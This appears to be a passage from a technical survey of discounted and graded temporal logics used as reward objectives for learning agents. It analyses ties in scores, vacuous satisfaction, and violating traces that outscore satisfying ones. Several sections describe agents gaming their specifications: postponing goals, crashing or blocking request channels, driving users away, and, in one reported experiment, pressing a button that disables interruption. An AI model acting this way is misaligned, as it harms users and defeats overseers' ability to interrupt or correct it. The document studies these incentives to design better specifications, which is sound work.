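| Step | Left side pays | Right side pays | Stored ζ before the step | Combined machine pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⅓ | 0 | 0 | ⅓ |
| 1 | 0 | ⅓ | ½ | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | ⅓ | ¼ | 1/12 |
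| 3 | 0 | ⅓ | −⅛ | ⅓ |
| 4 | 0 | ⅓ | −11/16 | ⅓ |

The left side leads at first because a negated "next" starts by giving the full reward. The right side overtakes it at step 2, where its reward of ⅓ minus the ¼ it has to make up leaves 1/12. After step 4, ζ is about −1.53, so the machine drops the left side and gives a reward of ⅓ at every later step. The discounted total is ⅓ + 0 + 4/9 × 1/12 + 8/27 = ⅔, where 8/27 is the sum of all discounted rewards from step 3 onwards.

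The machine needs only finitely many states, even though ζ is a real number, because any machine of this kind that is going round a loop outputs either 0 at every step or 1 − λ at every step. If both sides output the same value, a difference of 0 stays at 0, and any other difference grows by a factor of 1/λ per step until it reaches 1 or −1. If only one side outputs 1 − λ, it soon builds up a decisive lead. Either way, ζ takes only finitely many values before the machine drops a side or ζ settles at 0.

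The total is exact for a similar reason. After every step, the combined machine's running total equals the larger of the two sides' running totals, and dropping a side that can no longer end up larger doesn't change this. As the trace continues, the two sides' running totals approach their values, so the combined total approaches the maximum of those values.

"Eventually φ" means φ now, or φ one step later, and so on without end. Its machine starts a new copy of φ's machine at each step, keeps only the copies that could still give the highest value, and stops adding copies once a new one could no longer do so. The machine for "until" must also track a minimum for each possible end point, so its states contain sets of sets, and it may grow quickly. Even for F_λ p with λ = ⅔, the general construction produces six states, although two are enough: one that gives 0 until p holds, and one that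 gives 1 − λ from then on.

An agent can use the finished machine with any standard algorithm for discounted rewards, such as Q-learning. The agent treats each pair of environment state and machine state as one state, and the machine state serves as its memory. If the transition probabilities are known, policy iteration or linear programming finds an optimal policy. Jackermeier and Abate train a single agent to follow many formulas, and leave combining their method with this reward scheme to future work.

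### Several discount factors, or none

The charging robot shows why the construction doesn't extend beyond one discount factor. A finite reward machine always has an optimal policy with finite memory, but the robot's formula has none in that MDP, so no finite reward machine can reproduce its value. Letting the machine discount differently in different states wouldn't help. Alur and colleagues showed in 2021 that one can replace such discount factors with the largest of them by adding a chance that the run ends early. If the largest factor is 0.9, for example, a state with a factor of 0.8 becomes one with a factor of 0.9 and a 1/9 chance of ending the run. The result is an ordinary reward problem, which again has an optimal policy with finite memory.

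Computing an exactly optimal policy for several discount factors still appears to be an open problem in 2026, although unrolling a known MDP gives a policy arbitrarily close to optimal. *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (2026) solves a related problem, in which an agent maximises the expected utility of a discounted sum for a broad class of utility functions. It assumes a single discount factor, such as ½ or ⅓, whose inverse is a whole number, so it doesn't cover formulas like the robot's.

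Other research still uses Boolean LTL without discounted operators. A common approach rewards visits to an automaton's accepting states and discounts those rewards. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves, under an assumption about the product of the environment and the automaton, that some discount factor makes the best policy for the rewards also the best for the formula. In earlier results of this kind, how close to 1 the factor must be depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose an agent can gamble on reaching its goal at once with probability 0.99, or take a slow route that reaches it with probability 0.001 at each step and never fails. The slow route is better for F goal. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, the agent prefers the slow route only for discount factors above about 0.99999, and an even slower route would require a factor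 still closer to 1. The 2026 work describes guarantees for continuous states and actions as an open problem.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns policies for undiscounted formulas such as F goal without converting the formulas to rewards. PAC learning is possible if the agent knows the smallest non-zero transition probability, so the algorithm guesses it. At stage k, it sets its guess, tolerance and failure probability to 1/2ᵏ, simulates the environment, and computes a policy from the resulting model. Once the guess falls below the true minimum, the PAC guarantee applies. Later, the tolerance falls below the gap between the best and next-best deterministic memoryless policies, so any such policy within the tolerance is optimal. Because the failure probabilities have a finite sum, with probability 1 only finitely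 many stages produce a suboptimal policy.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the agent cannot tell when it has reached the decisive stage. If the smallest transition probability is one in a million, the guess is first low enough at stage 20. A small gap between policies can delay the guarantee much further. For an environment with five states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, the paper's general lower bound on the gap is about 10⁻²⁹, and the tolerance doesn't get that small until stage 97.

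In practice, the agent found good policies much sooner. On nine standard benchmarks, the policy's success rate settled at stage 2 in the median case. On one of them, a model of philosophers competing for forks, the agent found an optimal policy long before it could confirm that the policy was optimal, because the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the achievable probability began to converge only around stage 16.

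## Which satisfying traces still receive the same score?

Discounting gives the prompt trace a higher score than the late one, and a weighted average gives the prompt trace a higher score than the minimal one. Each graded formula separates the traces its author meant to separate, but many other satisfying traces still receive the same score.

### When one moment sets the score

In discounted LTL, the score of F_0.9 p depends only on when p first holds. After that, every policy is optimal, including one that makes p false again. The same can happen with nested operators. If p holds from step 2 to step 6, F_0.9 G_0.8 p scores about 0.54, and a second run of p from step 10 to step 14 doesn't raise the score.

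Under Yang and colleagues' definition of geometric LTL, with expiry probabilities of 0.1 for F and 0.2 for G, the second block does raise the score, from 0.54 to 0.62, because it offers another chance of success before the outer deadline. For F_μ p alone, though, any p after the first adds nothing to the score, as in discounted LTL.

The same thing happens in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for real-valued signals such as speed. Its score, called robustness, measures how far a signal is from the boundary between satisfying and violating a formula. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines a "critical time point" as the moment that determines the score. For "eventually" this is the moment with the highest value, and for "always" it is the moment with the lowest. Lowering the signal at that moment lowers the score, while small changes elsewhere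 usually leave it the same.

### One long gap or endless long gaps

"Always" (G) takes the lowest value over all steps. Suppose p holds at step 0, fails for 20 steps, and then holds forever. On another trace, p holds only at steps 0, 21, 42 and so on. G F_0.9 p gives both traces 0.9²⁰, or about 0.122, because the longest wait in each is 20 steps. Once an agent has left a 20-step gap, it gains nothing by making later gaps shorter. The table compares several ways of scoring these two traces and a third on which p always holds.

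| Score | No gap | One gap | Endless gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| G F_0.9 p | 1 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| G_0.9 F_0.9 p | 1 | 0.209 | 0.209 |
| F G F_0.9 p | 1 | 1 | 0.122 |
| G F_0.9 p ∨ ½·F G F_0.9 p | 1 | 0.5 | 0.122 |
| Geometric LTL, μ = 0.1 for G and F | 1 | 0.209 | 0.199 |
| Geometric LTL, μ = 0.01 for G, 0.1 for F | 1 | 0.130 | 0.035 |
| Long-run share of steps with p | 1 | 1 | 0.048 |

The two traces still receive the same score when the outer operator is discounted too. Alur and colleagues describe the outer factor as a preference for more p's in total, but the score changes only if the worst gap changes. Geometric LTL gives the two traces different scores because each gap adds another chance that the inner deadline expires. The difference is small unless the outer deadline is long.

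In discounted LTL, a specifier can put "eventually always" in front, as in the third row, but then a trace with one gap gets the same score as a trace with none. The formula in the fourth row ranks all three traces and needs only multiplication by a constant, which keeps model checking decidable. It still gives a trace with two gaps the same score as a trace with one.

The last row measures frequency. *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events* (Antonelli, Buda and colleagues, 2026) surveys logics built on this idea, including one with an operator that requires a formula to hold at, say, 90% of positions in the long run. This separates a trace with one gap from a trace with endless gaps, but not from one with no gaps, because a finite stretch doesn't change a long-run average. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (2015) shows how to verify certain formulas with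 such an operator on probabilistic systems, with the same complexity as for ordinary LTL.

That operator gives a yes-or-no answer. If the formula's value is the average itself, no algorithm can compute it in general, or even approximate it, as Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel (2014) proved in *Averaging in LTL*. Someone running a service might want to limit the average wait between request and grant. *Temporal specifications with accumulative values* (2014) gives a restricted branching-time logic in which one can state and check such a limit, but adding running sums or averages to LTL makes model checking undecidable.

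In discounted LTL, "and" has the same weakness as "always" because it takes the minimum score, which rises only if the lowest-scoring requirement improves. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020) proposes a property called shadow-lifting, which means that when all requirements score equally, improving any one of them should raise the total. The paper also requires φ ∧ φ to score the same as φ, but it drops associativity, the rule that grouping makes no difference, because it conflicts with shadow-lifting. The minimum is associative and unaffected by repetition, but it lacks shadow-lifting. Geometric LTL's product has shadow-lifting, but repeating a requirement lowers the score. An average has shadow-lifting and gives φ ∧ φ the same score as φ, but grouping changes the weights.

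Summing over time can break ties between runs, but it can also make the ranking worse. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) gives an example in which one run is strictly worse than another, yet both have the same robustness under the usual maximum and minimum. An additive score ranks the worse run lower. In another example, the usual rule gives the better ranking because a large margin early in the run distorts the additive score.

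### Fewer values than traces

An LTL[F] formula has finitely many possible values, but there are infinitely many traces, so some traces must receive the same score. These ties matter most for delay. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) explains that quality functions cannot replace discounting because they combine the values of subformulas at one position, regardless of how far along the run that position is.

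A specifier can imitate discounting for a while by writing

p ∨ 0.9·X p ∨ 0.81·X X p ∨ …

up to ten nested X's. This formula agrees with F_0.9 p for delays of up to ten steps, and beyond that it scores 0, as if p never held. Adding 0.3·F p at the end separates late from never, but all delays above ten steps still tie at 0.3. Each further delay that the specifier wants to distinguish needs another term.

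### Equal averages, different risks

A policy's score is usually its expected satisfaction value, so a certain ½ ties with an even chance of 1 or 0. Almagor and Kupferman give an example with a server that sends four messages, each over a channel that is noisy with probability p. An encoded message always earns ¾. An unencoded one earns 1 if the channel is clean, and is lost and earns 0 if the channel is noisy. The final score is the average over the four messages. For p = ¼, three controllers compare as follows:

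| Messages encoded | Expected score | Guaranteed score | Chance of losing a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ¾ | 0 | 68% |
| Two | ¾ | ⅜ | 44% |
| All four | ¾ | ¾ | 0% |

Unlike the ties between traces, this tie disappears if p changes slightly. At p = 0.1 the expected scores are 0.9, 0.825 and 0.75, so the controller that never encodes scores highest. In either case, the expected score does not reflect how the losses are spread. Almagor and Kupferman's guaranteed minimum does reflect this. Requiring a minimum of ⅓ rules out the controller that never encodes, and requiring ¾ leaves only the one that always encodes.

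In LTL[F], a specifier can also make the formula risk-averse, since any function from [0, 1] to [0, 1] is available. Taking the square root of the whole formula's value raises the score of a guaranteed ½ to 0.71 and leaves the gamble at 0.5, so the gamble now ties with a guaranteed ¼. For any continuous function, some guaranteed value ties with the gamble, and the specifier can choose the function so that this is the value they consider exactly as good as the gamble.

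### What the labels leave out

All these logics score the sequence of labels that a run produces. Suppose a server makes room for a grant by cancelling another user's job. If *request* and *grant* are the only propositions, this run has the same trace as one in which there was room already, so every formula gives both runs the same score, whatever its discounts and weights. The energy an action uses also has no effect on the score unless it changes the labels. To score such runs differently, the specifier has to add a proposition, such as *job_cancelled*, and a clause that mentions it.

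Labelling a behaviour in the trace does not lower the score unless the formula also has a clause that penalizes it. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009) compares three schedulers that all grant each request at once or one step later. The first issues grants constantly, the second grants at once but only on request, and the third delays its grants when it can. The formula G(request → F_0.9 grant) gives them 1, 1 and 0.9, so the first scheduler's unnecessary grants do not lower its score.

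Bloem and colleagues add numerical criteria that rank the systems satisfying a Boolean formula. One criterion is the long-run share of steps without an unnecessary grant. In the worst case, the scheduler that grants constantly scores 0 on it, while the prompt and slow schedulers both score 1. On another criterion, which penalises every grant, the slow scheduler scores ½ and the other two score 0. When a specification has several criteria, Bloem and colleagues rank them by priority and use a lower one only to break ties on the higher ones.

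A tie-breaker can also reward delay without limit. Suppose the formula is the undiscounted G(request → F grant) and the tie-breaker favors issuing as few grants as possible. A scheduler that issues one grant every k steps satisfies the formula and scores 1 − 1/k on the tie-breaker. Increasing k always raises this score, but no finite-state scheduler that satisfies the formula reaches 1. If the formula had a discount on F, the slower schedulers would already score lower on the formula itself.

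### Postponing the goal forever

An agent can also postpone a goal when nothing rewards the delay. Sharpless and colleagues (2026) show this in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* with an example that has two states and two actions. From either state, action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 leads to state 1. The agent starts in state 0, and its task is to reach state 1 eventually, with no discount.

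A common way to choose actions is to compute each action's Q-value, the best score still attainable after taking it, and pick an action with the highest. Here both actions always have a Q-value of 1, because an agent that stays in state 0 can still move to state 1 at the next step. Staying is therefore among the best actions at every step, but an agent that always stays never reaches state 1 and scores 0.

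One trace scores 1 and the other 0, but the actions tie at every step because staying for one more step loses nothing. A system that always stays therefore fails the task completely without ever choosing a lower-scoring action. Ordinary LTL has the same problem, since the example uses only the scores 0 and 1.

Discounting breaks the tie between moving at once and waiting. Under F_0.9, moving at once has a Q-value of 0.9 and staying one more step has a Q-value of 0.81. But the difference shrinks with distance. If the goal is 50 steps away, a wasted step lowers the Q-value by only about 0.0005, and an agent whose estimates are off by more than that may still dawdle.

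Without a discount, learning can also fail to find an optimal policy, because the equations for the values may have several solutions, according to *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Suppose an agent can either wait or make a single attempt that succeeds with probability 0.9. The value V of its position must satisfy V = max{V, 0.9}, which is true of every number from 0.9 to 1. If the agent starts with an estimate of 1, waiting never corrects it, and the attempt always looks worse than waiting.

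So and colleagues keep the undiscounted score and require the agent to reach the highest attainable score in the shortest possible time. Their method works as follows:

1. Compute the highest score attainable from the current situation.
2. Find the smallest number of steps in which some trace attains it.
3. Start a countdown timer at that number, and choose the action with the highest Q-value for the task with this time limit.

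In the example, the timer starts at 1. If the agent stays in state 0, the timer runs out before it reaches state 1, so moving is the only optimal action. The optimality proof works backwards from the deadline and assumes that the atomic propositions take finitely many values, which ensures that some finite step attains the best score. Without such a step, there would be no shortest time to aim for, as with Nakagawa and Hasuo's scheduler, which can always do better by waiting longer.

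A simpler version without a timer recomputes the shortest time from the current state at each step. It is also optimal but can take longer. In one illustration, the timer version reaches the best score in two steps and the simpler one in four, although the simpler one ends in a state better for the goal. The two policies have the same robustness, so some ties remain even among optimal policies.

Repeating tasks, such as G(q U r), allow the same postponement because the agent can always delay the next visit. The policy of So and colleagues pursues the goals in a fixed order, each in the shortest time, and then starts again.

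They also build a filter that overrides another controller only when its next action would make the specification unattainable. This doesn't guarantee completion, since an agent that stays in state 0 never triggers the filter. Completion is guaranteed if every "until" in the formula has a time limit. The filtered runs succeeded in demonstrations with two simulated agents and a small drone, but that guarantee doesn't cover them because their specifications include places to visit infinitely often without a time limit.

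The minimum-time rule and discounting can lead an agent to different choices. Suppose an acceptable place, worth 0.8, is one step away and an ideal one, worth 1, is five steps away. The minimum-time rule sends the agent to the ideal place, because it uses time only to break ties in score. With discounting at λ = 0.9, the acceptable place scores 0.72 and the ideal one 0.59, so the agent goes to the acceptable place. The minimum-time rule suits a specifier who would never give up quality for speed. It was developed by So and colleagues for systems without randomness, where the shortest time is a definite number.

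### Which ties need breaking

A defender of graded logics can answer that a tie is harmful only when the specifier prefers one trace to the other. If two errands can be done in either order, the tie lets the agent choose the easier order. Some researchers deliberately keep ties between traces that differ only in delay. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023), for example, discounts only at visits to accepting states, because the aim is to maximise the probability of satisfaction. When delay does matter, discounting for it breaks these ties, as intended.

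A score without any ties is possible, but few people would want it. Mandrali's discounted sum, with a weight of 1 for each step on which p holds and a factor of 0.4, gives different scores to any two traces with different patterns of p, because each step counts for more than all later steps combined. A trace on which p holds only at step 0 scores 1, which is higher than the 0.67 for a trace on which p fails only at step 0.

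The defence is convincing as far as it goes, but it relies on specifiers to notice where their preferences and the formula differ. This is easiest when the logic makes the distinction by default:

| Distinction | Discounted LTL | Geometric LTL | LTL[F] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early or late first p | By default | By default | Up to a delay written into the formula |
| One-step or two-step grant | With an added clause | With an added clause | With an added clause |
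| One long gap or endless ones | With an added clause | By default | With an added clause and a written-out gap length |
| Necessary or unnecessary grants | With an added clause | With an added clause | With an added clause |
| Safe or risky policy with equal expected scores | Only with a separate guarantee | Only with a separate guarantee | With a suitable function or a separate guarantee |
| Different behaviour, same labels | No | No | No |

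"By default" assumes that the specifier uses the discounted or expiring form of each operator. The gap example is probably the easiest to miss. Someone who writes G F_0.9 p to get frequent visits will see the score fall as visits become rarer, but may not realize that after a single lapse the formula stops rewarding frequent visits. Comparing the scores of a few sample traces before training would reveal this. Almagor and colleagues' method of fitting weights to sample traces could also help. If a person rates two traces differently and no choice of weights reproduces the ratings, either the formula is missing a clause or the traces are missing a label.

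## Does grading lower the score of vacuous satisfaction?

Almagor and colleagues wanted the empty trace to score differently from traces with requests. Discounting achieves this for most such traces, but it scores the empty trace higher.

### From a tie to a preference

The formula G(request → F_0.9 grant) scores 1 if there is no request and 0.729 if the only request is granted three steps later. An agent that can grant every request in the same step can also score 1, but any slower agent scores higher when it receives no requests.

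The difference is large enough to justify risks that Boolean LTL would rule out. Suppose a server always needs three steps to issue a grant. It can also try to shut down the request channel, but the attempt may crash the server, in which case requests keep arriving and never get a grant. In Boolean LTL, serving the requests scores 1, so any risk of a crash makes trying the shutdown worse than serving. With the discounted formula, trying the shutdown is better as long as the chance of a crash is below 27.1%.

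Discounting "always" as well gives the agent a reason to postpone requests. The score of G_λ φ is 1 minus the largest discounted shortfall of φ. For a request at step i with a grant n steps later, the implication is worth λⁿ at position i. It therefore falls short by 1 − λⁿ, which the outer operator multiplies by λⁱ. The trace scores

1 − λⁱ(1 − λⁿ).

With λ = 0.9 and a wait of three steps, this is 0.729 for a request at step 0 and about 0.906 for a request at step 10. As i grows, the score approaches 1, the value of having no request. Postponing a request can raise the score more than answering it faster. If the request comes at step 0, cutting the wait from three steps to two raises the score to 0.81, while keeping the three-step wait and moving the request to step 4 raises it to 0.82. Alur and colleagues need a discount on every operator for their learning guarantee, so a specifier who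 wants that guarantee must also accept the incentive to postpone requests.

The other logics also give the empty trace the maximum score. In this table, every grant lasts one step, and the discount factor is 0.9 or the expiry probability is 0.1.

| Formula | No request | Request at 0, grant at 3 | Request at 10, grant at 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean LTL: G(request → F grant) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted LTL, discount on F only | 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
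| Discounted LTL, discount on G and F | 1 | 0.729 | 0.906 |
| Geometric LTL, 2017 tables | 1 | 0.753 | 0.914 |
| Geometric LTL, expiry events | 1 | 0.729 | 0.906 |
| LTL[F]: G(request → F(grant ⊕_⅔ X grant)) | 1 | ⅔ | ⅔ |

The transition tables in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* give slightly higher scores because the outer "always" may expire while the request is still pending, and this expiry counts as success.

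Changing the discount factor, the expiry probability or the weight of the average doesn't help. The proposition *request* appears only on the left of the implication, so removing a request can raise the score but never lower it. A specifier who wants the empty trace to score less has to add a clause that becomes true when a request occurs.

### A cap on traces without requests

Almagor and Kupferman add such a clause to their scheduler. The whole formula is

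G(request → X(grant ⊕_⅔ X grant)) ∧ ¬(∇_¾ G ¬request).

The first half is the familiar one. In the second half, G ¬request is worth 1 if no request ever comes and 0 otherwise. Scaling turns the 1 into ¾, and the negation turns ¾ into ¼ and 0 into 1. "And" takes the minimum, so a trace without requests scores at most ¼, and any other trace keeps the score of the first half:

| Trace | First half | Second half | Score |
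|---|---|---|---|
| Request, then a prompt two-step grant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Request, then a prompt one-step grant | ⅔ | 1 | ⅔ |
| Request, then a one-step grant one step late | ⅓ | 1 | ⅓ |
| No request | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |
| Request, never a grant | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The empty trace now ranks below even poor service but above no service. Almagor and colleagues used the same clause in 2013 to "embed vacuity tests in the formula".

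The clause also works with discounting. Adding it to G(request → F_0.9 grant) ranks the empty trace below any trace whose longest wait is 13 steps or less. A wait of 14 steps scores 0.229 and the empty trace scores 0.25, so an agent that slow would still score higher with no requests. Raising the weight from ¾ to 0.99 lowers the empty trace's score to 0.01 and extends the limit to 43 steps. With a weight of 1, the empty trace scores 0 and ties with a trace on which the server never grants a request.

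The first request removes the cap, no matter when it comes or how easy it is to serve, so the clause moves the optimum from no requests to one. An agent that controls requests can make one when it has a grant ready, hold the grant for the full two steps, and block every later request. This trace scores 1, while a server that handles a thousand requests, 999 of them perfectly and one with a grant that is a step too short, scores ⅔.

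The agent may never make even that one request. The clause sets no deadline, so at every step the agent can still reach a score of 1 later. As in the two-state example of So and colleagues, an agent that looks only at the best attainable score can postpone the request forever and end with a score of ¼.

The clause is also wrong for formulas such as G(enemy_near → F enemy_far). Capping the score of traces without *enemy_near* would reward an agent for approaching the enemy once.

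### Who controls the requests

Almagor and Kupferman could answer that requests are inputs in reactive synthesis. Their scheduler cannot make or block requests, so it cannot arrange to receive only a single easy one.

This answer is correct for their setting, but the cap has little effect there. Their main construction makes each input true with probability ½ at every step, so a request eventually comes with probability 1 and the cap never affects the expected score. With the cap, the worst case is an environment that never makes a request, and every controller then scores at most ¼. Without the cap, a controller that always gives prompt two-step grants has a worst-case score of 1, and one that gives only late one-step grants has ⅓. With the cap, both have ¼, so we can no longer tell them apart by their worst-case scores.

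One way to avoid this is to leave silent runs out of the average. Almagor and Kupferman show how to maximise the expected score given that the inputs satisfy some LTL assumption, which could be F request. Another way is to compare the system's score on each input sequence with the best score possible on that sequence, as Almagor and Kupferman do in *Good-Enough Synthesis*. With the capped formula, the best possible score on a silent input is ¼, so the ratio of the two scores is 1 for a system that earns ¼ there. A short grant to a single request still has a ratio of ⅔.

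Both methods stop working once the system can influence its inputs. Suppose that half of all runs have easy requests, which score 1, and the other half have hard requests, which score ⅓. A server that accepts them all has an expected score of ⅔. If it blocks the hard requests, those runs contain no request and are excluded from the average, so its score rises to 1. *Good-Enough Synthesis* gives an example of the same problem with ratios. A cleaning robot works in a building where the environment opens and closes the doors, and its score is the number of rooms cleaned divided by the number of rooms with open doors. A robot that cleans six of ten open rooms scores 0.6. If it could shut the doors to the other four, it would score 1.

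In reinforcement learning, the answer holds if the agent's actions don't affect the probability of a request. A traffic-light controller in a simulator that generates cars at random meets this condition. The condition fails when stepping on a square on the floor triggers the request, because the agent can walk around the square. Many real services fall between these cases, since users who have waited too long may stop asking. Almagor and Kupferman's method can handle inputs that depend on earlier outputs, but it finds the controller with the highest score, and that controller will drive users away if doing so raises the score. They mention a related "annoying phenomenon" from Boolean synthesis, in which a system meets its specification by making the environment's assumption fail. They suggest giving cooperation with the environment a high value in the formula, which again requires the specifier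 to define cooperation.

### Asking for earlier or more frequent requests

If one request is too few, the specifier can require requests to come early or to keep coming. The next table covers clauses joined to G(request → F_0.9 grant) with "and". In the "one easy request" trace, the agent makes a request at step 0, grants it at once and blocks everything else. In the "constant easy requests" trace, the agent makes a request at every step, grants each at once and blocks everything else. In the "real service" trace, users make a request every five steps, starting at step 0, and each request gets a grant three steps later.

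| Added clause | No request | One easy request | Constant easy requests | Real service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.729 |
| ¬(∇_¾ G ¬request) | ¼ | 1 | 1 | 0.729 |
| F_0.9 request | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.729 |
| G F request | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.729 |
| G F_0.9 request | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.656 |

The formula F_0.9 request removes the incentive to postpone the first request, but it requires nothing after that request. It also lowers the score when users happen to arrive late. If the first user arrives at step 10, no service can score above 0.349.

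G F request requires infinitely many requests, though one easy request every million steps is enough. G F_0.9 request penalizes long gaps between requests, and it is the only clause in the table that lowers the score of real service. Just after a request, the next one is four steps away, so the value there is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. The server could raise its score by adding its own requests between its users' requests. If the outer "always" is discounted too, the requests don't have to continue. Fifty steps of easy requests followed by no more requests give G_0.9 F_0.9 request a value of about 0.995.

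All of these clauses mention only whether a request occurs, so an agent can satisfy them with requests that nobody needed. A more promising repair is to replace the request with a proposition *need*, which holds whenever a user wants something, whether or not the message got through. The agent then gains nothing by blocking messages under G(need → F_0.9 grant). This repair requires a method of detecting needs that the agent can't interfere with, and the agent still benefits from discouraging users from needing the service if it can.

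Verification engineers can guard against vacuous satisfaction without penalising runs that contain no requests. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems (Preliminary Version)* (2015) adds two requirements on the system as a whole to the request formula. At least one possible run must contain a request, and on at least one possible run the responses must eventually stop. The second requirement excludes systems that keep responding forever on every run, whether or not there are requests. Both requirements help find modelling errors, but they are weak training objectives. For example, a policy that lets a request through once in a million runs meets the first requirement.

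A vacuity test can also be separate from the score. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) checks individual recorded signals for vacuity. Take the requirement that every request in the first 5 seconds gets an acknowledgement within 10 seconds. The algorithm finds the period in which a request can affect the verdict, here seconds 0 to 5, and checks whether one occurred then. If none did, the signal is vacuous, even if a request came at second 7, and the engineer should not treat it as a useful test. This is essentially the same check as in the ¼ cap, but passing it earns no reward, so a learning agent has no incentive to make a request just to pass.

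### An audit of trained agents

Bacchiani also measures vacuity separately from the reward, but for whole policies after training. Each episode has a fixed length, so the formulas use finite-trace LTL, where F reset requires a reset before the episode ends.

The audit applies the model checkers' replacement test to each successful trace, using whichever of "true" and "false" makes the formula harder to satisfy. In the FrozenLake clause G(act → F reset), replacing *reset* with "false" leaves G ¬act, so the reset mattered only if the trace visits *act*. The vacuity of a policy is

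V = 1 − Pr[the replacement breaks satisfaction | the trace satisfies the original formula].

For example, a policy that steps on *act* and then resets in 30% of its successful runs has V = 0.7. If a policy never succeeds, V is undefined.

A high V may result from the environment rather than the policy, so Bacchiani computes the lowest V that any sufficiently successful policy could have. In FrozenLake this minimum is 0, so an agent can succeed and still make the reset matter every time. Bacchiani also compares each policy with other learned policies that have a similar task reward and a satisfaction probability within 0.02 of its own. A policy's excess vacuity is its V minus the average V of these other policies.

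Besides the end reward and the progress reward, which both depend on the formula, Bacchiani trained agents with the task's own reward. The environments include standard benchmarks and published safety tests:

| Environment | Clause or condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | G(act → F reset) | Mean excess vacuity 0.237 with the end reward, −0.165 with the progress reward, −0.073 with the task reward |
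| Taxi | G(maintenance_flag → F visit_R) | Every policy avoids the maintenance flag |
| Office | G ¬decoration | Every policy takes a free route around the decorations |
| Water tank | After a switch, the valve must stay in its new mode for a while | V = 0 with both formula-based rewards |
| 9 × 9 grid with bombs | G(bomb_streak_3 → X ¬bomb_contact) | Successful policies in 28 of 28 runs with the progress reward, none with the other two |
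| Absent supervisor | G(supervisor_absent → ¬punishment) | Satisfaction probability 1 with the progress reward, 0.5 with the other two |
| Interruption button | G ¬button_pressed | 47 of 50 agents with the task reward press the button that disables interruption, none with the other two |

The taxi and water tank tasks show how much vacuous satisfaction depends on whether the agent controls the trigger. The taxi can complete its job without raising the maintenance flag, but the water tank's dynamics force the controller to switch modes, so the clause about switching mattered on every successful run. In the bomb grid, agents trained with the task reward or the end reward never satisfied the formula, even after one million and two million episodes respectively, so there was no vacuous satisfaction to measure.

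The FrozenLake result is the only one where equally successful policies differed in vacuity depending on the reward. The difference persisted when Bacchiani multiplied the rewards by 0.1 or 10, changed the learning rate and exploration schedule, and used a second learning algorithm. For agents trained on the task reward, the 95% confidence interval is −0.190 to 0.033, which includes zero, so they may be no more or less vacuous than comparable agents.

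The audit also covers whether a clause influenced training. One could test this by weakening the clause, retraining the agent and comparing the policies, but the original and weakened formulas can share optimal policies, so a difference may only reflect which one each agent happened to find. There are also simpler problems, such as two different edits that produce the same formula. Only 631 of 4,526 parts of 173 published specifications passed Bacchiani's checks for these. To show that influence is measurable in principle, Bacchiani trained FrozenLake agents on two incompatible goals, one that required a visit to *act* and one that forbade it. The two groups learned clearly different behaviour, with a distance of 0.618 between their patterns of visited states, against a threshold of 0.026 for chance differences.

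All the environments are small enough for exact calculation. With neural networks or continuous control, V would have to be estimated from sampled runs, and the floor would be harder to compute.

None of the experiments used a graded score. The end reward depends only on whether the trace satisfies the formula, and the expected total with the progress reward rises linearly with the satisfaction probability. The audit therefore gives no direct evidence on whether discounting makes agents more vacuous, but it does show what a discount would change in FrozenLake. Without one, the route through *act* and the route around it are both optimal, and some agents learn the first. If the clause were G(act → F_0.9 reset) and the reset came three steps after *act*, the route through *act* would score 0.729 and the route around it would score 1. An agent that learned to visit *act* and reset would then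 have missed the optimum.

For policies with high vacuity, Bacchiani recommends adding scenarios that force the trigger, because we haven't seen how such policies behave when the clause matters. One could do the same when training with a discounted formula. If an episode starts on *act*, the agent can't avoid the trigger, and the discount rewards a quick reset. But in episodes that start elsewhere, the agent still does best by staying away from *act*.

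## When does a violating trace score higher than a satisfying one?

An agent that walks around *act* still satisfies its formula. Discounting can also give an agent a reason to violate one. Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel and never let its battery run flat. The formula is F p ∧ G q, where p means that the parcel has arrived and q that the battery has charge. If both operators have the discount factor λ, discounted LTL gives a trace the value

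min(λⁿ, 1 − λᵐ),

where n is the first step at which p holds and m the first at which q fails. If q never fails, the second term is 1.

With λ = 0.99, a robot that keeps its battery charged forever and delivers at step 100 satisfies the formula and scores 0.37. A robot that delivers at step 60 and runs out of battery at step 69 violates the formula but scores 0.50, so an agent that maximizes the score would choose the violating trace. A check that requires a score of at least 0.4 would also pass a system that always produces the violating trace and fail one that always produces the satisfying trace.

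### Overlapping scores

A violating trace can score higher than a satisfying one when "and" joins F_λ p and G_λ q. A satisfying trace can then score close to 0 because p comes late, and a violating trace can score close to 1 because q fails late, so no cut-off separates the two groups. Neither operator causes this on its own. Under F_λ p, violating traces score 0 and satisfying traces score more. Under G_λ q, satisfying traces score 1 and violating traces score less.

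For every discounted formula, Almagor and colleagues construct two ordinary LTL formulas. On lassos, one is true exactly when the score is above 0 and the other exactly when it is below 1. Here, a score above 0 means that q holds at step 0 and p eventually holds. A score of exactly 1 means that p holds at step 0 and q always holds. F p ∧ G q is stronger than the first of these conditions and weaker than the second.

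A satisfying trace is easiest to outscore when it delivers late. The trace with a delivery at step 100 scores lower than any trace that delivers sooner and keeps q true until step 46. If the delivery came at step 10, a violating trace would have to deliver before step 10 and keep q true until step 234 to score higher.

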